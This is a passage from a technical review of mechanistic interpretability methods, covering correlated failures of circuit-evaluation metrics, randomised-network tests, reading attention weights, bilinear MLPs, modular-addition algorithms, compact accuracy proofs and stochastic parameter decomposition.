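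The study also reports how often KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference misrank the same pair. These metrics score circuits rather than find them, but their error counts can be compared with the number expected if errors were independent, a comparison we lack for the discovery methods. Among the edited circuits in ordinary models, the three metrics failed on 17.8, 18.4 and 29.2 per cent of comparisons. If those failures were independent, all three metrics would be expected to fail together on 1,448 of the 151,605 comparisons, but the study found 5,809 joint failures.

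This calculation overstates the dependence, because some settings are hard for every score. Suppose three independent scores each fail half the time in one setting and 5 per cent of the time in another of equal size. Their pooled failure rate is 27.5 per cent, which predicts joint failures in 2.1 per cent of cases, but the real share is 6.3 per cent. The remedy is to multiply the rates separately for each task and each type of replacement, and then add up the results. The published counts for edited circuits make this possible:

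| Edited circuits | Expected from pooled rates | Expected from separate rates | Observed joint failures | Observed with a gap of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks in ordinary models | 1,448 | 3,059 | 5,809 | 2,378 |
| Ten InterpBench networks | 402 | 4,377 | 14,864 | 6,851 |

The last column counts joint failures in which the better circuit matched the model's answers at least 5 percentage points more often. On InterpBench, the correction removes most of the apparent dependence between the methods, reducing joint failures from 37 times the expected number to 3.4 times. In ordinary models, they fall from 4.0 times to 1.9 times.

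Some of the remaining excess may also be spurious. Pairs of circuits differ in difficulty even within one task. The study also used only 100 prompts to decide which circuit in a pair was better, so it may have ranked some similar circuits in the wrong order, which would make all three scores seem to fail together. Wrong rankings can't explain the whole excess on InterpBench, because joint failures on pairs with a large gap already exceed the total number of joint failures expected.

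For circuits from discovery methods, joint failures also exceed the pooled expectation, with 1,354 observed against 368 expected in ordinary models and 3,019 against 267 on InterpBench. Only 144 and 150 of these joint failures, respectively, involve a gap of 5 points or more, so near ties matter much more here.

It is unsurprising that scores computed from the same interventions fail together. The study attributes these failures to "context distortion", in which components inside the circuit receive unusual inputs because the test has replaced the signals from outside. To check this, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, trying up to 50 subsets per pair. In 96 cases, a subset reversed the wrong ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible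 groups of connections was enough. However, the researchers ran no matched random controls, so it is unclear how easily a similar change would reverse any close ranking. The study also relies on resampling to judge which circuit is better, so it shows that the scores fail to track behaviour but does not directly show that they fail to find the mechanism.

### When thousands of explanations pass

Unlike a built network, which has one intended circuit, a network that learned its task freely may have no single correct explanation, at least by the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

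They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, with the rest removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each. One neuron can have several readings because the gate it computes depends on the threshold chosen. For example, if its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true and 2 when both are, it computes OR with a threshold of 0.5 and AND with a threshold of 1.5.

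Their second search started from the algorithm, as DAS does. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these use different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms, looking for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

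Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

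The tests were lenient in that a circuit passed if it worked alone, even if the full network did not need it. A function of two binary inputs also has only four cases, so it rules out few algorithms, whereas a language task may rule out many more. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in larger models should show why. If it persists, one explanation can get a perfect score from two methods even though thousands of incompatible explanations would have scored equally well.

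### Networks that have learned nothing

The right answer is also known for a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method reports there is a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper lists similar results for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, and they also occur with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a piece of information from activations.

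The proposed remedy is to run the same method on the trained network and on B randomised copies. If T measures how well the explanation fits, then

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high as in the trained network) / (B + 1)

If none of the 20 copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three do, p is 4/21, or 0.19.

The paper applied this to probes, using 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but did not differ significantly from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. In a third test, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M, and the comparison model had random layers on top of the trained embeddings. The embeddings explained about 45 per cent of the variation. The random layers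 reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random layers.

These experiments cover only probing, but the test could also expose some patching errors. The illusory direction in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP would probably fail the test, since the direction had a stronger effect when the MLP's weights were random. The test would not reveal a dormant backup head that a method missed, because it checks only for false discoveries.

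Beating random networks also doesn't single out one explanation, which the paper calls the deeper problem. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit with either head alone then reproduces the behaviour, and both of these circuits are as small as possible. Ablating one head at a time in the full model helps show that both heads belong in the circuit, because the answer survives each ablation and only a circuit with both heads predicts that. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer and which kinds of explanation they considered, and report every explanation that fits equally well.

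### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured whether patching, ablation, EAP and DAS err on the same components more often than independent methods would. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* has already done much of the computation by running its four discovery methods 30 times on each of ten InterpBench networks. Someone could compare the resulting circuits with the built-in ones. The comparison should use heads and MLPs instead of edges, because the study's reference circuits keep every outgoing edge of each true component. In one network this expanded 30 listed edges to 587, many of which may carry nothing important.

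The smallest adequate study would look like this:

1. Run exact patching in both directions, zero ablation, EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main InterpBench networks, and let each method select as many components as the true circuit has.
2. Run DAS on every head and MLP. A strong effect in a spare component counts as a false inclusion.
3. For each pair of methods, count the shared misses and the shared false inclusions. Calculate the expected numbers within each network before adding them up, so that hard networks do not create a false correlation.
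4. Repeat the study with different prompts for each method.

The last step tests whether shared errors come from the sample of prompts or from the methods' assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that every search for a sparse circuit averages scores over a limited set of prompts and then applies a cut-off, which can turn small fluctuations in the scores into different circuits. Methods that use the same prompts share some of these fluctuations. If the excess of shared errors disappears when each method uses separate prompts, it came from the sample, but if it remains, that would point to the methods' assumptions.

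### How closely do built networks resemble language models?

InterpBench networks are more realistic than Tracr networks. Gupta and colleagues showed that the weights of InterpBench networks are distributed more like those of networks trained in the usual way. When they ablated the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds, accuracy in the InterpBench networks also tracked accuracy in these ordinary networks more closely than accuracy in the Tracr networks did. But the ordinary networks were trained on the same small tasks. The IOI network in InterpBench has 6 layers with 4 heads each and a 64-dimensional residual stream, while GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 768 dimensions. Each InterpBench network performs only one task, so training puts little pressure on it to pack many features into the same dimensions, as language models are thought to do.

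The training also discourages self-repair. Patching an assigned component must change the output exactly as it does in the compiled program, so a backup head that compensated for the patch would be penalized. Independent errors on InterpBench would therefore be weak evidence that the methods err independently on GPT-2 small, where backups cause several methods to miss the same heads.

Misranking was also more common in ordinary models than on InterpBench. For circuits from the four discovery methods, KL divergence with resampling misranked 18.0 per cent of pairs in ordinary models, compared with 8.7 per cent on InterpBench. With zero replacement, the figures were 41.2 and 28.9 per cent. The tasks and circuits differed too, so the realism of the models may not be the only reason.

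Several methods share a failure that researchers can observe in ordinary models without knowing the true circuit. A complete explanation of a language model should reproduce its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that the hand-built circuits it tested, and those from most automated methods, did not adequately account for the models' errors and often preserved mainly the correct behaviour. All these circuits are therefore missing something, but not necessarily the same components.

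## What can be read from the weights without running the model?

Static weight reading multiplies and decomposes the trained matrices. Unlike patching, ablation, EAP and DAS, it needs no forward passes, so it uses no prompts and inserts no replacement values. It works best on attention heads, because most of what a head does is linear.

### What a head attends to and what it writes

The four weight matrices of a head only ever act in pairs. Elhage and colleagues therefore combine them into two, the QK matrix for where the head attends and the OV matrix for what it writes:

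W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK and W_OV both act on residual stream vectors, whose coordinates have no fixed meaning. In a one-layer model without MLPs, researchers can rewrite both matrices in terms of tokens by using the embedding matrix W_E, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns vectors into logits. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the attention scores between tokens, and W_U W_OV W_E gives the effects on the logits. Each product has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary.

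Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens and that the second product contains these values:

| Token attended to | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit of "gave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| "John" | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| "gave" | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The diagonal is strongly positive, so the head copies tokens, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. If the head gives 80 per cent of its attention to "Mary" and 10 per cent to each of the others, it adds 0.8 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.3 to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts 0.5 from that of "John".

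With a real vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries for each head. Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues, whose sum equals the sum of the diagonal. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied. But the summary can mislead. A table with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, even though the second token lowers its own logit by 1.

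The matrices can also reveal a model's mistakes. Suppose one head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending back to "keep". What the head writes depends only on the token it attends to, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind by searching the matrices for large entries.

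### How one head feeds another

A head in a later layer can build its queries, keys or values from what an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues measure each possibility with a composition score. For keys, the score is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV belongs to the earlier head, W_QK to the later one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score for queries uses the transpose of W_QK, and the score for values uses the later head's own OV matrix.

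Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions and an earlier head reads and writes only the first. Its composition score with a later head is 1 if the later head's keys depend only on the first dimension, 0 if they depend only on the second, and 0.71 if they depend equally on both. Random matrices also have nonzero scores, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape.

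A composition score does not show what passes between the heads. Singular value decomposition (SVD) can help here, because it splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the decomposition reads its input along one direction v, multiplies the result by σ and writes it along another direction u. If the first σ of the product W_QK W_OV is much larger than the rest, the connection between the heads amounts to a single signal, and u₁ and v₁ are the directions along which to look for it. Neither the score nor the decomposition accounts for how often real text produces a signal along those directions.

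### Induction heads

Induction heads continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley" appeared earlier in a text, and the latest token is again "D". In the first layer, a head that attends to the previous token has copied "D" to the position of "urs". In the second layer, the induction head attends to "urs" because its position carries the copy of "D", and raises the logit of "urs".

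If this account is right, the QK matrix must match each token with itself along the path through the previous-token head, and the OV matrix must copy. Elhage and colleagues checked a two-layer model without MLPs and found that both matrices had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues for every induction head. They had picked out these heads partly by their high composition scores, but the sign was still a real test because a high score does not show whether the product favours matching tokens or penalises them.

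The induction mechanism does not depend on particular words, so it should also work on text unlike anything in training. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right positions. This is good evidence that the structure found in the weights also applies to new inputs. It is weaker evidence that anyone would have found the mechanism from the weights alone, because attention patterns on ordinary text had already suggested it.

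The simple account is also incomplete. A software bug distorted the first published diagram of composition scores, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. Using path patching, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise found that the simplest account left most of the effect unexplained. We can learn from the weights that a path exists and would perform the right operation, but not how much of the behaviour depends on it.

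### Why an ordinary MLP blocks the reading

An MLP computes W_out f(W_in x), where f acts on each neuron separately. Because f is nonlinear, the two matrices can't be multiplied into one the way W_O and W_V can, and the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. For example, if f(z) = max(0, z) and two features contribute +2 and −3 to a neuron's input, the neuron outputs 0, whereas the first feature alone would have produced 2.

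Part of an MLP's computation can be read from the weights. In a one-layer model, W_in W_E shows which tokens excite each neuron directly, and W_U W_out shows how each neuron changes the logits. But the weights do not directly show how the neurons jointly turn tokens into logit changes. This is a large gap because MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, as Elhage and colleagues note.

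Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid the problem by changing the architecture. A bilinear MLP multiplies two linear functions of the input, Wx and Vx, entry by entry, and has no other nonlinearity. Its output along any chosen direction is then exactly

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(v₂ᵀx)² + …

The matrix Q comes from the weights and the chosen direction, and the λs and vs are its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. In the smallest useful case, one neuron multiplies x₁ by x₂, and the formula becomes

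x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The input (1, 0) gives ¼ − ¼ = 0, and (1, 1) gives 1 − 0 = 1. This is the AND gate for which noising and denoising gave different results, and the interaction between its two inputs appears in Q as an off-diagonal entry.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. When the context suggests a negative word and the current token is a negation such as "not", the circuit promotes positive words instead. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A feature for negative sentiment activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel, but adding a negation feature strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the true activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit,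 but across features in three language models, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 on inputs where the feature was active.

Pearce and colleagues got clearer answers from their tests on images. They trained one classifier to output "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector reproduced the target, so they could recover the rule without the dataset. In a digit classifier trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors showed overfitting to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1 per cent of examples, a weakness that a sample of ordinary images would rarely have exposed. Without running a forward pass, they used those pixels alone to construct a mask that caused misclassifications.

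The method applies only to models with bilinear layers, which most current language models do not have. Pearce and colleagues report that these layers perform as well as the usual ones when trained for the same time, and slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data. In deeper models, the researcher also needs meaningful output directions to analyse. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, so their language results still depend on activations.

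### Two ways to add on a clock

Some small networks with ordinary MLPs are regular enough to read anyway. The standard example is modular addition, where the network receives a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so 8 + 7 = 3.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a one-layer transformer places the numbers on a few circles. It represents a as cos(ka) and sin(ka) for a handful of frequencies k. A Fourier transform of the weights, which rewrites them as sums of waves, makes these frequencies visible. The network then gives each possible answer c a logit proportional to

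cos(k(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Their sum is 450 degrees, the same position as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Researchers call this the clock algorithm.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, discovered that some networks use another method. The pizza algorithm averages the two points and then doubles the angle. The midpoint between 8 and 7 is at 225 degrees, and doubling this again gives 450. But averaging also moves the point towards the centre of the circle, so the logit becomes

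|cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c))

The numbers 8 and 2 are on opposite sides, so their midpoint is the centre. The first factor is then zero, and this frequency gives no information about the answer.

Both algorithms start by placing numbers on circles, so finding circles in the embedding weights does not show which one a network uses. They differ later, mainly in the MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues established what the MLP does by running it on every possible input.

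Yip and colleagues worked out the same step from the weights, using networks with p = 59 and constant attention. For most neurons, one frequency accounts for over 96 per cent of the variation in the input and over 98 per cent of the variation in the output weights. If a neuron's input wave has a phase shift of φ, its output wave has a shift of almost exactly 2φ, and the shifts are spread roughly evenly round the circle. With infinitely many neurons, their sum would be the integral

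∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

taken over a full circle. Each real neuron supplies one rectangle under this curve, as in a textbook method for estimating areas.

Yip and colleagues checked all inputs and found that the error of this approximation was 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. From the weights alone, they could prove only that it was below 48 to 70 per cent. These bounds are informative because they are below 100 per cent, but they are at least ten times looser than the measured error. The account also fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had the same main frequency at the input and output of every neuron.

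Yip and colleagues also used the weights to explain why the clock formula accounts for 98 per cent of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula only 86 per cent, even though the network's main computation is the pizza algorithm. They found that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This response favours the right answer where the pizza algorithm is weakest, which makes the combined output fit the clock formula more closely.

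### Proving accuracy from an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of this kind to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all its inputs. Their networks must output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They have one layer with one attention head, and no MLP or normalisation.

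The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. In an SVD of the token part of the attention scores, the largest component is about 620 times as large as the next and depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. Each increase of 1 in that number multiplies the attention by about 3.4. In the copying table, the diagonal entries average 21.7 higher than the others.

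These averages show how weights can support a claim about many inputs at once without a forward pass. The hardest kind of sequence contains one largest number and three copies of the number just below it, such as 30, 29, 29 and 29. The 30 gets 3.4 units of attention and the three 29s get 3 in total, so the output still favors 30 by about 1.5 logits. But a proof must use the actual entries instead of averages, and must account for everything the explanation leaves out.

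Gross and colleagues assume that the unexplained parts take the values most harmful to accuracy, a method they call pessimal ablation. The resulting bound holds whatever the true values are, unlike a score from mean or resample ablation. The table shows results for some of their 102 proof strategies, averaged over 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
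| check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| check combinations of two | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| the same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| check two, with a simplified direct path and a crude bound on the remainder | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The networks' true accuracy is 99.92 per cent in every row. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. It works because softmax averages over the numbers attended to, so if the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The last proof guarantees practically nothing, because its bound is too crude to rule out that the direct path, by which the final number reaches the output without passing through the head, outweighs everything else. That path actually contributes very little.

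A more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. Among proofs that treat the attention scores as depending on size alone, the guarantee was tighter for networks in which this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations from any source. The tightness of the guarantee measures an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

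Small errors are the main obstacle. A hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but a proof that assumes nothing about the signs must allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. A loose bound may reflect a missing explanation of why errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

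### Attempts to extend the proofs

Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to derive one from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary of features that reconstructs the activations of many layers at once. The error bound grows from layer to layer according to

ε_new = K ε_old + τ

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference and τ is the error that the layer adds. If K is 2 and τ is 0.1, the bound reaches about 410 after twelve layers. For whole models, the bounds are indeed still vacuous, though for a single MLP layer they are not.

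Part of τ comes from several features acting on one neuron at once. The researchers trained crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter language model with a penalty on such interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, these crosscoders retained about 60 per cent of the MLP's performance, compared with 10 per cent for standard ones. But a crosscoder learns its features from activations, so a proof of this type would use the weights to check an explanation that came from forward passes.

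*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software, which can certify that a circuit in a vision model agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, or for a continuous range of patched values. The guarantee does not depend on a few sampled inputs or one replacement value, but it holds only within the region that the researcher chose.

### What static reading leaves open

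Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the input, so the weights fix the relative sizes of attention scores better than their absolute sizes. If a head's scores for two tokens are 4 and 2, 88 per cent of its attention goes to the first token. If normalisation halves both scores, that share falls to 73 per cent. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis.

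In deeper models, earlier layers have added to the embedding by the time the residual stream reaches a late head, so multiplying that head's OV matrix by W_E describes its effect on an input it may never receive. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their copying test for the Name Movers by using the stream after the first MLP, but that required running part of the model.

Superposition is a further difficulty. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features cannot all be perpendicular. For example, three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each have a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. A head that reads the first feature will therefore also respond to the other two, at half strength and with the opposite sign. Whether this matters depends on how often the features occur together in the data. *Open Problems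 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so even a correct reading of one head may not correspond to one function.

*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an undated guide to judging interpretability claims, points out that weights can also contain abilities the model never uses. In the three-token table, the head would copy "gave", but this has no effect if the head never attends to "gave". In a one-layer model, we can check this from the QK matrix. In a deep model, attention depends on what earlier layers have computed, and therefore on which activations actually occur. Reading one head's weights can also miss an ability the model has. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a zero weight for some token pair only because another head already does that job.

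These methods are harder to apply to larger models. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so its expanded OV tables would contain about 360 billion entries. Its 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers have 28,512 composition scores, which a computer can calculate easily but a person cannot interpret one by one. Compact proofs are also limited by size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion combinations of three tokens and 2.5 billion combinations of two. Only the pairs are few enough to check, and proofs based on pairs guaranteed an accuracy of about 70 per cent at best in a network with a single head.

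## Which errors does weight evidence catch, and which does it share?

Some weight evidence requires no forward passes, but much of it requires many. Static reading uses only the weight matrices. Bounds over all inputs use the matrices and an explanation, which the bound tests. Parameter decomposition trains on data to split the matrices into parts, and parameter edits change some of the weights and measure how the model's behavior on prompts changes. The more a method depends on running the model, the more it shares the weaknesses of patching and ablation.

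### What the copying scores added in IOI

The evidence for the IOI circuit comes mostly from patching, but Wang and colleagues also checked the weights of the Name Movers and found copying scores far higher than an average head's. Path patching had already picked out these heads, so the weight check did not find them independently.

The result was partly predictable. Path patching had shown that the heads directly raise the correct name's logit, and they attend mainly to that name, so they had to be copying it in some sense on those prompts. But the score could still have been low if the heads relied on something that later layers add at the position of "Mary", because the calculation starts from the residual stream after the first MLP. The calculation also uses no corrupted prompt or replacement value, so a bad choice of either cannot explain the high score.

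The original check examined the weights only of heads selected by patching, so it would have missed any copying head that patching missed. Gong and colleagues later started from heads that copy names and found the same three Name Movers without ablation. This is stronger support than the original check, although their search also used attention patterns and direct contributions from runs on IOI prompts.

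The same search found some of the documented backups. A backup has the same matrices whether it is active or dormant, so a copying score can find it without anyone removing the Name Movers. The score can't show which copying heads the intact model relies on.

### Two explanations of the same weights

Reading the weights does not guarantee agreement either. The clearest example comes from small networks trained to combine two shuffles into one. With five cards there are 120 possible shuffles. The network receives shuffles x and y and must output the shuffle z that has the same effect as y followed by x. Shuffles form a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Adding hours on a clock is the same task for a different group.

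Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix ρ, multiplies the two matrices, and gives each candidate z the logit

tr(ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z)⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal. The logit is largest when z is the right answer. For a clock, the matrices are rotations and the formula reduces to the clock algorithm. Their evidence came from the logits, weights, activations and ablations of a network trained on five-card shuffles. Two families of matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the embeddings had a rank of only 17, out of a possible 120.

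*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) studies the same task and proposes a different algorithm. In the proposed algorithm, each neuron tests whether the combined shuffle has a simple property, such as sending the first card to the third position. The neuron's two inputs cancel if the shuffle has the property; otherwise, the neuron can become active and favour the shuffles without it.

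Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. In the simplest case for five cards, the network assigns a number a[k] to each position k and has a neuron for every pair of positions i and j:

max(0, a[x⁻¹(i)] − a[y(j)])

Here y sends the card at position j to position y(j), and x sends the card at position x⁻¹(i) to position i. If y(j) = x⁻¹(i), the card at j ends up at i, and the neuron outputs zero. Otherwise the neuron may be active, and when it is, it lowers the logit of every candidate that sends j to i, relative to the other candidates.

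Suppose there are three cards, with a = (0, 1, 2), where y changes nothing and x swaps the first two cards. The candidate "no change" sends position 1 to itself, and the neuron for that move outputs a[2] − a[1] = 1, which counts against the candidate. The neurons for the moves in the right answer all output 0. For any candidate, the differences add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and counts against that candidate.

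This argument holds only if every neuron uses the same numbers a. If the neuron for "1 to 1" used numbers that fell from position 1 to position 2, it would output 0, and the wrong answer would tie with the right one. Stander and colleagues explain when a neuron's inputs cancel, but their account does not rule out such ties. Chughtai and colleagues claim that the neurons multiply matrices but do not specify how.

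Wu and colleagues used their own account and the coset account to derive accuracy bounds for 100 networks. For each proof, they build an idealised network from the account and calculate the correct answer's margin over the other answers. They then bound how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones, and count an input as correct only if the margin exceeds that bound.

Proofs based on the coset account gave a lower bound of 0 per cent on accuracy for every network. Proofs based on Wu and colleagues' own account gave an average bound of 50.4 per cent and took about a third as long as running every input. Their bound was near 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for most of the others. Many of the networks that failed used different numbers a in different neurons or lacked neurons for some pairs. Gross and colleagues had reported that their proofs gave no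 qualitatively new insights, but here failed proofs led the researchers to networks they did not understand. All 100 networks fitted the individual observations of both earlier teams, so those observations alone could not have revealed the difference.

The zero for the coset account is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues wrote that proof themselves and accept that some of its worst-case allowances may have been too strict. Their other test does more to undermine the earlier evidence. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with causal interventions. When Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the coset account could not hold, the results still seemed to support it.

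The two earlier teams described the weights correctly but disagreed about the algorithm that used them. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's embedding has the form their own account requires if and only if it has both properties the earlier teams reported. The conflict was narrower than *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) suggests when it cites the dispute as a case of two peer-reviewed papers with contradictory conclusions. Wu and colleagues' combined account also explains why networks learn one of two equally large families of matrices much more often than the other, since the common family needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

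### Splitting the weights into parts

In the shuffling networks, researchers could use known mathematics to decide which patterns to look for. Parameter decomposition is meant for networks where no such mathematics is available. It splits the weights into parts, chosen so that the network's output on each input depends on as few of them as possible. The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), stored every part as a full-sized set of network parameters. It used gradients to estimate which parts mattered for each input, so it relied on the same local linearity as attribution patching.

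Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient estimate with random ablation. Their method (SPD) writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

where each part reads one direction V and writes another, U. There can be more parts than the matrix has dimensions, which allows for superposition. Training then repeats four steps:

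1. Take an input and predict an importance g for each part, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed).
2. Multiply each part by a random number between its g and 1.
3. Run the network with these weights and compare its output with the original network's.
4. Adjust the parts and the predictions so that the outputs match, the importances stay low and the parts still add up to W.

Suppose one part reads a feature for French and another reads a feature for questions. On a French statement, the question feature is zero, so the method can remove any share of the second part without changing the output, and that part's importance falls to 0. On a French question, both parts are needed.

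The choice of data matters because the method learns importance only from the training inputs. If the training text never contains "marzipan", the weights that make the head switch to French at that word never affect the output, so training cannot distinguish them from weights that do nothing. The parts must still add up to the original matrix, so these weights remain in what is left over, which a researcher could in principle search. Activation patching on the same text would leave no such remainder to search.

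In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 had a mean importance above one in a million. A part that was fully important at only one position in ten million would fall below this cut-off. On average, the model needed 205 parts at each position in a text. When it ran with only the parts needed at each position, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training computation.

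The VPD method also searches for the most damaging way to remove the parts marked as unimportant. This guards against empty explanations that work like a lookup table, with a separate part that reproduces the right output for each training input and is marked as unimportant on every other input. Such an explanation passes if the test removes all the unimportant parts at once, but it fails if some of them stay in and interfere.

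VPD only partly passes this harder test. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so removing some combination of supposedly unimportant parts can severely damage the output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not aim for complete robustness, since a thorough search can exploit tiny amounts of interference between unused parts, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

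Removing parts in any combination deals better with cancellation than with backups. If two parts cancel, removing one alone changes the output, so the method must mark both as needed. But if either of two parts is enough for the right answer, the method can mark only one as needed, and it is penalized less for marking one than for marking both. The backup then looks unimportant on that input, as it does under single ablation. It shows up only if some other training input depends on it.

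The researcher's settings also affect which parts a method finds. APD and SPD both decomposed a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, but they gave different results for its output matrix. APD split the matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 parts that were always active together, which amounts to a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor setting, but SPD also split the matrix into about one part per function when they made its penalty on importance too strong. Researchers can check these results against theory in a toy network, but they can't do this in a language model.

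Connecting the parts into a circuit also depends on activations. VPD uses gradients to graph which parts influence which others, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that gradients underestimate influence through saturated attention, the error that AtP∗ tries to correct.

### Weight Patching

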